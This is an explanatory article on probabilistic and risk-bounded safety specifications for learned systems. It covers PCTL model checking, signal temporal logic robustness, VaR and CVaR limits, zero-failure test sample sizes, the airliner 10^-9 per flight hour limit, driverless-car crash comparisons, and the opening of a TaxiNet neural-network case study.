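# Probabilistic and risk-bounded specifications for stochastic learned systems

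## What a probabilistic requirement says

A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough that someone can check the system against it. Many specifications are absolute. For example, a sorting program must put every list in order, and a railway signal must never admit two trains to the same stretch of track. A probabilistic or risk-bounded specification sets a numerical threshold instead, because chance affects what the system does. It might require a warehouse robot to reach its goal with probability at least 0.99, or require the average loss over the worst 1% of its journeys to stay below a stated limit. Such requirements suit learned systems in particular, such as neural-network controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data and which must then deal with weather, traffic and people.

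The mathematics is older than these systems. In operations research, Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) showed how to plan industrial operations under uncertainty, and their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) permits violations of a constraint up to a set probability. Computer scientists began to verify probabilistic programs in the 1980s, focusing mainly on randomised algorithms, which are hard to reason about when several processes run at once (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2025). Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), now a widely used language for such requirements, followed in 1994. The limits on risk came from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000) showed how to choose a portfolio that keeps the average of its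 worst losses low, and noted that the method would also work elsewhere.

### Why "never fail" is unusable

*Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes a probability limit as a compromise, because requiring a constraint to hold for every possible value of the uncertain data "could be too costly or even impossible". For example, any controller that lets a pavement delivery robot leave the depot will collide under some run of wheel slips, sensor faults and sudden pedestrians, so the robot can rule out collisions only by making no deliveries. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) gives a less extreme case, a rescue robot in a collapsed building. Planning for the worst case may leave the robot with no path through the rubble, while planning for the average case may lead it to take a path that usually works but occasionally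 ends the mission.

Learned components make the absolute requirement even harder to meet. In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point to the fragility of neural networks and to the long tails of training data, which are conditions such as unusual weather or light that occur too rarely for the network to learn them well. They expect failures to become less frequent as the technology improves. Testing would then become harder, because rarer failures take more trials to find.

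A usable probabilistic requirement specifies the event, the exposure, the reference distribution and the limit. An inspector cannot check "the robot is 99% safe" because it gives only a number.

The event is whatever counts as failure, such as contact with a person at more than walking pace. The exposure is the unit over which the probability is measured, such as an hour, a task or a whole mission, and the same number means different things for different exposures. A robot with a failure probability of 0.001 in each hour, independently of the other hours, has a probability of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, of failing at least once in 1,000 hours. Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish the rate of failure over a period from the probability of failure at any point. Standards for safety-critical equipment sort acceptable rates and probabilities into bands called safety integrity levels. Airliners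 have a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for their worst failures.

The reference distribution is the distribution of conditions over which the failure probability is defined, such as dry weekday mornings in one town, or all deliveries in a year, including those in snow. It is the item most easily left out of a requirement. One example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues is that a server's response should take more than one second with probability at most 0.02. The event and the limit are explicit, and the exposure is evidently one response, but the distribution is part of the model of how requests arrive. If the traffic changes, the probability changes too, even if the server stays the same.

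### Markov chains and PCTL

The simplest way to write down a reference distribution is as a Markov chain, a model in which the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. It consists of a set of states, an initial state, a table of transition probabilities in which each row sums to 1, and labels that mark the states of interest. If the next state depends on more of the past, the modeller can include that information in the state, for example by making "travelling with a low battery" a separate state.

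A simple model of a delivery robot has three states: travelling, delivered and failed. At each step, a travelling robot delivers with probability 0.9, keeps travelling with probability 0.09 and fails with probability 0.01. Once it has delivered or failed, it stays in that state. A path is one possible sequence of states, and its probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so travelling for one more step and then delivering has probability 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081.

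PCTL puts a probability bound on a path statement ψ, which is built from a small set of operators. The formula P≥p[ψ] is true in a state when the paths that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least p. The comparisons ≤, < and > work the same way.

| Operator | Notation | A path satisfies it when | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | X a | a holds at the next step | X delivered: 0.9 |
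| Until | a U b | b holds at some step, and a at every step before that | travelling U delivered: 0.989 |
| Bounded until | a U≤k b | the same, with b arriving within k steps | travelling U≤2 delivered: 0.981 |
| Eventually | F a | a holds at some step (short for "true U a") | F failed: 0.011 |
| Always | G a | a holds at every step (short for "not eventually not a") | G not failed: 0.989 |

The numbers in the last column come from a recursion. Let x(k) be the probability of delivery within k steps for a robot that is still travelling. With no steps left, x(0) = 0. With k steps left, the robot either delivers now, or waits and has k − 1 steps left, or fails:

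x(k) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × x(k−1) + 0.01 × 0.

This gives x(1) = 0.9, x(2) = 0.9 + 0.081 = 0.981 and x(3) = 0.988. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the probability x is the same before and after a wait. It therefore satisfies x = 0.9 + 0.09x, which gives x = 0.9/0.91 = 0.989. The requirement "deliver within two steps with probability at least 0.98" holds, but "deliver eventually with probability at least 0.99" fails. More time does not help with the second requirement, because the robot fails permanently with probability 0.01/0.91 = 0.011. Only a more reliable robot reduces that probability.

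With many states, the single equation becomes a system of linear equations, one for each state. This system has no unique solution, because the "failed" state leads only to itself and its equation is therefore x = x, which every number satisfies. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* describes the standard remedy. The algorithm first searches the graph of transitions for the states whose probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1, fills in those values, and solves for the rest, which then have a unique solution. The running time grows linearly with the length of the formula and polynomially with the number of states, but a realistic model can have too many states for a computer to store. When the model fits in memory, the analysis covers all of its behaviour, whereas simulation covers only a sample. The results apply to the machine only as far as the model's transition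 probabilities are right.

PCTL evaluates each probability limit at a state, so one limit can be nested inside another. Teaching slides for PRISM, a widely used program for checking such formulas, contain the example "send → P≥0.95[true U≤10 deliver]", which means that in a state where a message has been sent, the probability of delivery within ten steps is at least 0.95. An engineer can put this formula inside "always" to require the same probability after every message, not only the first. Probability 1 is weaker than certainty. A robot that delivers with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise waits will eventually deliver with probability 1, but the model still contains a path on which it waits forever.

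*The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) proves that it is highly undecidable whether any chain satisfies a given PCTL formula. This is a different problem from checking the formula against a particular chain. The result means that no program can screen every PCTL requirement for contradictions before someone tries to build the system.

Most systems also make choices. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain in which an agent picks an action at each step, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. The agent picks actions according to a policy, which may depend on only the current state or on the whole history, and may be randomised. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain, so everything above applies.

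When no policy is fixed, a PCTL limit on an MDP can be read in two ways. In the usual verification reading, the limit must hold for every policy, so a checker tests "at least p" against the minimum probability over policies and "at most p" against the maximum. This reading suits choices the agent doesn't control, such as those made by an adversary or an unpredictable scheduler. When the agent makes the choices, the limit only has to hold for one policy, and the task is to find such a policy.

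Suppose the delivery robot also has a slower route, on which at each step it delivers with probability 0.5, keeps travelling with probability 0.499 and fails permanently with probability 0.001. If it always takes the slow route, it eventually delivers with probability 0.5/0.501 = 0.998, but it delivers within two steps with probability only 0.7495. The slow route therefore meets only the requirement for eventual delivery, and the quick route meets only the two-step requirement. No policy meets both, even one that switches between routes or chooses randomly.

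Finding a policy that meets a probabilistic requirement is generally much harder than checking whether a given policy meets it. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) reports that finding one is NP-complete (no known method is fast on every instance) even when the policy must take one fixed action in each state. Policies that use memory and randomness can satisfy requirements that simpler ones cannot, but it is unknown whether any algorithm solves the general problem for them.

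### Signals and margins

PCTL treats time as a count of steps and the world as a list of states. A vehicle's position and speed are real numbers that vary over seconds. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for such signals. Its basic statements are numerical comparisons, and its operators carry time intervals. In one of the paper's examples, the absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6. After a trigger, it must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

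Lindemann and colleagues have a delivery robot too, and theirs moves in a plane. It must stay out of regions C and D from time 0 to time 3, reach region A at some moment between times 1 and 2, and reach region B within one time unit after that. In symbols:

G[0,3](not C and not D) and F[1,2](A and F[0,1] B).

This formula is true or false of one recorded journey and involves no probability. STL adds a margin, called robustness, which is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when it does not. The size of the margin shows by how much the signal satisfies or violates the formula.

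The usual calculation scores the innermost parts of a requirement first, then combines the scores. The score of a comparison such as "distance to the wall is at least 1 metre" is the distance minus 1. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score over its interval and "eventually" the highest. "Not" flips the sign. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall for a minute and come within half a metre of a charger at some point in that minute. If its closest distance to the wall is 1.3 metres, the first part scores 0.3. If its closest distance to the charger is 0.4 metres, the second part scores 0.1, so the robustness of the whole requirement is 0.1. If it had come no closer to the charger than 0.7 metres, the robustness would have been −0.2.

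Lindemann and colleagues give the exact notion a geometric meaning, as the radius of the widest tube around the signal inside which every other signal also satisfies the formula. It therefore measures how much disturbance the journey could have withstood. The tube is hard to compute, so the min-and-max score serves as a practical substitute. But when a formula mixes metres with metres per second, the units affect which part has the smaller score, so the designer has to choose scales that make a shortfall of 0.1 about equally serious in each part.

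If the robot's surroundings are random, the robustness is random too. The negative of the robustness serves as a loss that is large when the robot breaks the rule badly, and limits on risk apply directly to this loss.

### Limits on the tail

Let Z be a loss, with larger values worse and values up to zero acceptable, and let α be a small fraction such as 1%. A chance constraint is a condition that must hold with at least a stated probability, here

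P(Z ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α.

If Z is the negative of an STL formula's robustness, this means "satisfy the formula with probability at least 1 − α", except for borderline signals whose robustness is exactly zero.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest loss t for which P(Z ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α, so at most a fraction α of cases exceed it. The chance constraint is therefore equivalent to VaR ≤ 0. Neither measures how bad the cases that exceed the threshold are. For example, two controllers might each cause no loss in 99% of runs. In the remaining 1%, the first scratches some paint, a loss of 10, and the second injures someone, a loss of 1,000. At α = 1%, both have a VaR of 0 and satisfy the chance constraint.

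Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1% it is 10 for the first controller and 1,000 for the second. The general definition, in the form Nemirovski and Shapiro use, is

CVaR(Z) = the minimum over τ of τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)]/α,

where E stands for the average. The number τ is a trial threshold. The formula adds to it the average overshoot beyond it, scaled up by 1/α because only a fraction α of cases should lie in the tail, and the VaR is a value of τ at which the minimum occurs. At α = 5% the first controller has τ = 0 and a CVaR of 0.01 × 10/0.05 = 2. The worst 5% of its runs consist of the 1% that scratch paint and another 4% in which nothing happens.

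The last case shows why the formula is useful. People often explain CVaR as the average of the losses at or above the VaR. For the first controller at α = 5%, the VaR is 0 and every run has a loss of at least 0, so this average is the overall average of 0.1. That explanation is correct for smoothly spread losses but fails when losses are concentrated at a few values, as they are with accidents. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, give the general rule that CVaR is a weighted average of the VaR and the losses beyond it. In the example, the weights are 4/5 on 0 and 1/5 on 10. Notation also varies. Akella and colleagues label a risk measure by the worst fraction of outcomes, and Nemirovski and Shapiro by the remaining fraction, so the same 1% tail has the subscript 0.01 in the first work and 0.99 in the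 second.

CVaR's second advantage is that it is subadditive, meaning that the CVaR of a combined loss never exceeds the sum of the individual CVaRs. VaR can violate this property. Suppose each of two independent robots causes a loss of 10 with probability 0.9%. At α = 1%, each has a VaR of 0, but the pair has a VaR of 10 because the probability of at least one loss is about 1.8%. The CVaR is 9 for each robot and about 10.1 for the pair, well below the sum of 18. Akella and colleagues list subadditivity among the conditions for a "coherent" risk measure, which CVaR meets and VaR does not.

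Since CVaR is never smaller than VaR, a design with CVaR ≤ 0 also satisfies the chance constraint. The probability of violation is the average of a step function that is 0 for acceptable losses and 1 for the others. Because steps are hard to optimise, Nemirovski and Shapiro replace this one with convex functions that lie on or above it. The tightest replacement in the family they consider is a ramp, and the condition it produces is exactly CVaR ≤ 0. This condition is more cautious than the chance constraint. The paint-scratching controller satisfies the chance constraint at 1% but fails the CVaR condition by a wide margin. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on what a loss of 10 means to the people concerned. The choice of α matters as much. At α = 1, CVaR is the plain average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case, where the difficulty with "never fail" returns.

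### Noise, ignorance and confidence

All the probabilities so far describe randomness in the world. The delivery robot would sometimes fail even if its engineers knew that its failure probability was exactly 0.01. Usually they only have an estimate from trials, which could be wrong. More data reduces this uncertainty about the probability, but not the randomness of the robot's failures.

An interval model keeps them apart by giving each transition probability as a range. Suppose the chance of permanent failure per step is between 0.005 and 0.02, and the chance of waiting is still 0.09. The probability of eventual delivery is then between 0.978 and 0.995. A requirement of "at least 0.98 eventually" holds at the upper end of this range and fails at the lower end, so we cannot yet tell whether the robot meets it. A cautious engineer uses the lower end and rejects the robot for now.

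More data narrows the range, though sometimes slowly. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) builds interval models from observed transitions, without assuming equations for the system. The estimation error falls roughly as n^(−1/(3+d)) for n observations of a system with d state variables. With two state variables, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and with seven it takes about 1,000 times as much.

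Data are random too, so an unlucky batch of trials can make a bad system look good. Confidence is the probability, over the random data, that a procedure yields a true bound. A claim such as "failure probability at most 1%, with 95% confidence" is a two-level guarantee, in which the 1% describes the robot in its surroundings and the 95% describes the test. The 95% means that, for any system, the procedure will yield a false bound at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular robot has a 95% probability of being within the limit, because the robot's failure probability is a fixed number that either meets the limit or doesn't.

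The most useful two-level guarantee takes three lines to derive. Run n independent trials, drawn from the reference distribution, and suppose that none of them fails. If the true failure probability q is above p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − q)^n, which is less than (1 − p)^n. So if n is large enough that

(1 − p)^n ≤ δ,

a system worse than p produces a clean record with probability below δ, and a tester who sees one may state "failure probability at most p" with confidence 1 − δ. For p = 1% and δ = 5%, n must be at least ln 0.05/ln 0.99 = 298.1, which means 299 trials. At 95% confidence, 3/p is a good approximation for small p.

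A robot can meet the requirement and still be likely to fail the test. With a true failure probability of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A plan that allows one failure can support the same conclusion, but it requires 473 trials, and the tester must choose it before testing begins.

Testing many versions also makes the stated confidence level misleading. If a developer tests twenty versions in turn, all with a true failure probability just above 1%, and ships the first to pass, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The developer will still report "95% confidence" for that version. In practice, test runs are also often not independent. Three hundred runs down one corridor on one morning may provide much less evidence than three hundred runs sampled independently from a year of deliveries.

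The zero-failure rule also assumes that the system was finished before the trials began. Designing a system around the sampled conditions takes many more samples, because the design can fit the sample. For a design with 200 adjustable quantities, a violation probability of 1% and 99% confidence, Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a sufficient sample size of 285,063. The zero-failure rule requires 459 for a finished system at the same probability and confidence.

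In both calculations, raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials than lowering the permitted failure probability. At p = 1%, moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the required number of failure-free trials from 299 to 688. At 95% confidence, moving from p = 1% to p = 0.1% raises it from 299 to 2,995, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million.

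## Airliners: the limit of one in a billion per flight hour

Airliners have a much stricter limit than one in a million. Each way in which an airliner's systems could cause a catastrophe must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion, or 10^−9, per flight hour. This limit is based on a few round figures. No manufacturer can measure such a low rate before an aircraft enters service.

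### Where the number came from

The usual derivation appears in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules and guidance for large aeroplanes that also covers the safety of aircraft systems (paragraph 25.1309). Historically, accident records showed about one serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes per million flight hours. Aircraft systems accounted for about 10% of these, or one per ten million hours. EASA reasons that new designs should do no worse, which gives a limit of 10^−7 per hour for all systems together.

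Nobody can check that total until engineers have analysed every system on the aircraft numerically. Setting a separate limit for each failure condition avoids this problem, but it requires a guess at how many there are. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or its occupants caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all flight information in the cockpit while the aircraft is in cloud. The regulators assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing 10^−7 equally among them gives each a limit of 10^−9 per flight hour.

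The division goes back to Concorde, according to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s current circular on paragraph 25.1309 (AC 25.1309-1B). In the 1960s the British aviation authority limited the combined probability of all Concorde's catastrophic failure conditions to 10^−7 per hour. It set no limit for individual conditions, because its overriding rule was that no single failure, however improbable, should cause a catastrophe. During certification the authority found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results, so it assumed at most a hundred catastrophic conditions and allotted 10^−9 to each. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

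Other accounts start from different accident rates. Vertical, an aviation magazine, puts the rate from all causes in the 1970s at about four per million hours. A tenth of that is 4 × 10^−7, and regulators then aimed for 10^−7 to improve safety. Vertical's starting rate is four times EASA's but leads to the same limit, because EASA's account only requires new aircraft to match the past record.

The limit also follows from the size of a fleet, without any accident records. Suppose that 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10^7 hours in total. If the type has a hundred possible catastrophic failures and its designers expect none of them in that time, each can have a probability of at most about 1/(100 × 10^7) = 10^−9 per hour. An early written source for this argument is Lloyd and Tye's *Systematic Safety* (1982), quoted by Ladkin (2024) in *Difference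 between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Lloyd and Tye start from the limit instead. They calculate that with a hundred possible failures at 10^−9 each, 100 aircraft would suffer one catastrophe in about 30 years, which they consider close to "virtually never". That description is generous, because an average of one catastrophe in the life of the fleet means a 63% chance of at least one, if all hundred failures are exactly at the limit.

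The two derivations share only the figure of a hundred conditions. The accident-based one depends on the past record and a judgement about how much of it new aircraft may repeat. The fleet-based one depends on how many aircraft fly and for how long. Fleets have grown a great deal since 1982. Ladkin puts the number of Boeing 787s in service at 1,115. If each flew 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, together they would fly about 1.1 × 10^8 hours, and the fleet argument would then require about 10^−10 per condition. Koopman (2024), in an earlier message under the same title, suggests that the limit could easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive if the aim is never to have such a failure on any aircraft of a type. He adds that lowering the number eventually stops helping, because most of the remaining failures are ones that no designer anticipated.

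The FAA doesn't use either derivation to defend the number today. It states that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that it keeps them because the safety achieved in service remains acceptable. This is a reasonable defence, but the service record is evidence for the combination of fail-safe design, engineering judgement and numerical analysis, and doesn't show how much the number itself contributes.

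### What the limit covers

The 10^−9 limit is the strictest step on a scale that ties probability to severity. The FAA uses these steps:

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10^−3 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10^−5 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10^−7 or less |
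| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10^−9 or less |

The event in this requirement is a single failure condition, so an aircraft with a hundred catastrophic conditions could meet every limit and still have a combined rate of 10^−7 per flight hour. The exposure is a flight hour, and the reference distribution is all the flying that the aircraft type will do. EASA defines the average probability as the predicted number of occurrences over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. Engineers usually calculate the probability for a flight of average length and divide by that length.

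Averaging over a whole flight could hide a danger that arises only at certain moments. Suppose a fault in the landing system has a probability of 5 × 10^−9 on each flight, and flights last ten hours. The average is 5 × 10^−10 per hour, which is within the limit. For a condition tied to one phase of flight, the FAA instead divides the probability per flight by one hour, which gives 5 × 10^−9, and the design fails. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA can still count a calculated value up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10^−9.

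Since no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, the calculation normally concerns combinations of failures. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present with probability 1/1,000, and a second failure that would be catastrophic in combination with it occurs at a rate of 10^−6 per hour. The product is 10^−9 per hour. Engineers can estimate each factor from experience with components, even though the combination is too rare to measure directly.

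The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A leaking pipe that soaks both units, or the failure of a shared power supply, could make the true probability hundreds of times higher. Manufacturers therefore have to look for shared causes, for example by examining everything installed in the same zone of the aircraft. This search relies on engineers' judgement, so the 10^−9 figure depends on their judgement that nothing links the components as well as on measurements of the components themselves.

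The calculation excludes errors, such as a wrong requirement, a design mistake or a slip by the crew. EASA distinguishes these from failures, in which a part no longer works as intended, although errors can cause failures. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to crew and maintenance errors. For software, as for other complex systems, it accepts controls on the development process instead of a probability. A statement that a flight computer meets 10^−9 therefore normally refers to its physical parts and assumes that its software is correct.

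### Why testing cannot show it

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed why running software and counting its failures can't practically confirm such a low failure rate. For a rate of 10^−9 per hour, the zero-failure rule requires about 3/10^−9 = 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours for 95% confidence. That would take some 340,000 years on one test unit, or about 900 years across the 787 fleet at 3,000 hours a year for each aircraft.

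Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a stricter example, a failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for one failure on a single unit is then 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units it is still 114 years.

A program with a given fault fails every time it meets the same input, but the time of failure is still random because nobody knows when the aircraft will next meet the conditions that trigger the fault. Littlewood (2000) makes this argument in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, in reply to some engineers' objection that software has no failure probability. Software therefore does have a failure probability, which depends on the reference distribution.

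Butler and Finelli used published data on six programs to examine whether developers could save time by finding faults, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a line to the logarithm of each program's failure probability per input after successive fixes, and extended it to the rate that their ten-hour mission requires. In one program the probability fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the line reached the required rate after 23 fixes. Even if the trend held to that rate, finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

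The difficulty is that testing finds the frequent faults first, and each fix removes less of the remaining failure rate than the one before it. In data on large IBM systems that Littlewood reproduces, about a third of the faults would each show up only about once in 5,000 years of running. Debugging one command and control system took 6,380 seconds of running time to reach an average of 289 seconds between failures, and 74,364 seconds to reach 1,054. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so for safety-critical programs Littlewood recommends treating the corrected program as new and counting only the failure-free running since the last change.

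### Redundancy, process and prior belief

Redundancy is the standard reply, because engineers use it to make very reliable hardware out of ordinary parts. For software, separate teams write three versions of a program and the aircraft follows the majority. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each version fails on one run in a million, independently of the others, two or more will fail together with a probability of about 3 × (10^−6)² = 3 × 10^−12. At one run per second, this is about 10^−8 per hour. If the versions are not independent, the hourly probability could be anywhere between 0 and about 10^−2.

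Independence is a reasonable assumption for physical faults in computers with separate casings and power supplies. But programmers writing separate versions of the same software can misread the same requirement or make mistakes on the same hard case. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts. Their programs failed on about seven in 10,000 inputs on average, so the experiment doesn't settle how often much better versions would fail together. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment could settle this. If single versions failed at 10^−5 per hour and pairs failed together at 10^−7, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and assuming independence would give a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low. Redundant versions may well make an aircraft safer, but using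 them doesn't establish the software's failure rate.

Aviation regulators rely mainly on process standards. The FAA calls this approach development assurance and requires more rigour where failures would be more severe. Developers must show that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. For software, the usual standard is DO-178. At its highest level, tests must show that each condition in every decision in the program can independently change that decision's outcome. This process finds mistakes, but nobody has a formula for converting it into a failure rate. The best evidence for the approach is the service record of aircraft built this way, which is evidence about conventional software written to detailed requirements.

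In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini examined how far such indirect evidence could go. They used a Bayesian argument, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If an assessor with no initial idea of the rate treats all rates as equally plausible, then after t failure-free hours the probability of surviving s more hours is t/(t + s). Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To believe after a feasible test that the failure rate is around 10^−9 per hour, the assessor must have believed almost as much before the test.

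Good development practice, formal proofs and experience with similar products can all justify some prior belief. But a test of a few thousand hours can neither confirm nor correct a belief about failure rates a million times lower than it can measure. Littlewood returned to this work in 2000 and called the claims that failure-free running can support "fairly modest". Butler and Finelli saw two options, to relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach or to give up measuring it by experiment, and found neither very appealing. Aviation has in effect chosen the second option for software.

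### Reactors, factories and cars

Nuclear regulators also started from risks that people already bear. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy statement on safety goals limits the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living near the plant, to 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Much as in aviation, regulators take a background rate, choose a fraction of it by judgement, and divide the result among parts of the plant.

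A reactor's protection system has to act only when something else goes wrong, so its target is usually a probability of failure per demand. Littlewood reports that the requirement for the software-based system at Sizewell B, a British power station, was 10^−3. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 simulated demands without a failure. That is feasible, and engineers did extensive statistical testing of the software after licensing. The target is a million times larger than the airliner limit of 10^−9, though the two aren't directly comparable because one is per demand and the other per flight hour.

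For industrial equipment, the international standard IEC 61508 derives the target from the hazard. The designer estimates how often an accident would happen without protection, decides what frequency is tolerable, and requires the protection system to reduce the first to the second. If a vessel would overpressurise once in ten years and the tolerable frequency is once in 5,000 years, the protection may fail on at most one demand in 500. This falls in the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels. For equipment that works continuously, the strictest level allows between 10^−9 and 10^−8 dangerous failures per hour. Each level spans a factor of ten for convenience, and the scale probably follows aviation's.

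The automotive standard ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. For the most critical class, the usual target for random hardware failures is below 10^−8 per hour, though manufacturers may instead derive a target from field data on a trusted earlier design. Software is again subject to process requirements. Koopman notes that ISO 26262 treats an event as improbable if it is unlikely to happen to any single vehicle, whereas aviation considers all aircraft of a type together. Ten million cars each driven 400 hours a year would total four billion hours, so a failure with a rate of 10^−8 per hour would happen about 40 times a year. But he also notes that a catastrophic car crash typically involves one or two people, while an airliner crash involves one or two hundred.

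### Driverless cars and the human driver

The benchmark for driverless cars is the crash rate of human drivers, who have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles on US roads. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is roughly 3 × 10^−7 per hour, some 300 times the aviation limit, although that limit applies to one failure condition rather than to the whole vehicle and its driver. The crash rate includes errors of every kind, whether a sensor broke or the software misjudged a gap. Large fleets can measure crash rates, at least for the more common kinds of crash.

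Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published the largest comparison with human drivers, covering more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo counts 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, regardless of who was at fault. The headline of Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, wrongly gives this figure as injuries rather than crashes. These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for the human benchmark and 185 for Waymo. With counts this large, chance cannot explain the gap. An earlier analysis by Waymo (2026), of more than 220 million miles through March, also found an 82% reduction.

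The comparison could still mislead if the human benchmark is wrong. Waymo uses an average crash rate for the areas where it operates, and an earlier version of its safety page specified surface streets, which excludes motorways. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may not be safer than a careful driver. Quartz (2026) reports that the research includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re and has passed peer review, and that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The 82% applies to those roads and is weak evidence about safety in places such as a snowbound village.

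An outside study found a smaller advantage for a broader class of crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted crashes serious enough for a police report. Waymo had 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers over about 222 billion miles in the same places and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in one of the four cities, Austin, which the overall average does not show.

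Severe crashes are much rarer, so there is less evidence about them. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than the human benchmark, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 crashes for the benchmark and three for Waymo. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine over the same distance, which would still be 85% below the benchmark. The reduction in serious crashes is therefore well supported, if the benchmark is right.

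Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so at most about three of its crashes can have been fatal. If none was, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, about the same as the rate for human drivers on all US roads. One fatal crash would raise the limit to 1.7, and two to 2.3. To show an 80% reduction in fatal crashes, similar to the reduction for injuries, Waymo would need about 1.4 billion miles without a fatal crash. The right comparison would also use the death rate on the same city streets, which may differ from the national rate.

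The large reduction in injuries and the still larger reduction in serious injuries are reasons to expect fewer deaths too. This assumes that roughly the same proportion of injury crashes are fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers. A rare software fault could break that pattern. For example, a car that fails to recognise one unusual obstacle might hit it at full speed, with no earlier minor collisions to reveal the problem. The 270 million miles also span several years of software changes. If engineers applied Littlewood's rule for safety-critical programs and restarted the count after each change, the current version would have driven far fewer miles.

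## Two aircraft systems with neural networks: computing the failure probability

Waymo can count crashes, but a system not yet in service has no such record, so engineers have to calculate its failure probability from what they know about its parts. This is harder for a neural network than for a pump or a power supply, because the network's errors depend on its input. Two research groups have nevertheless done it for aircraft systems that contain a neural network, one that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera and one that tells pilots how to avoid a nearby aircraft.

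The two studies treat different parts of the system as random. The taxiing study estimates how often the network makes mistakes and assumes that the aircraft moves exactly as commanded. The collision-avoidance study proves which advice the network can give in each situation and assumes probabilities for how the two aircraft move.

### TaxiNet's error rates

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From one camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between the aircraft and the line. A conventional controller then uses the two estimates to steer left, steer right or go straight.

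Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how likely this arrangement is to fail. Their industrial partner supplied two safety limits. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, which would put it off the taxiway, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be difficult to manoeuvre. In PCTL these become two queries:

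P=? [F off the taxiway] and P=? [F turned too far].

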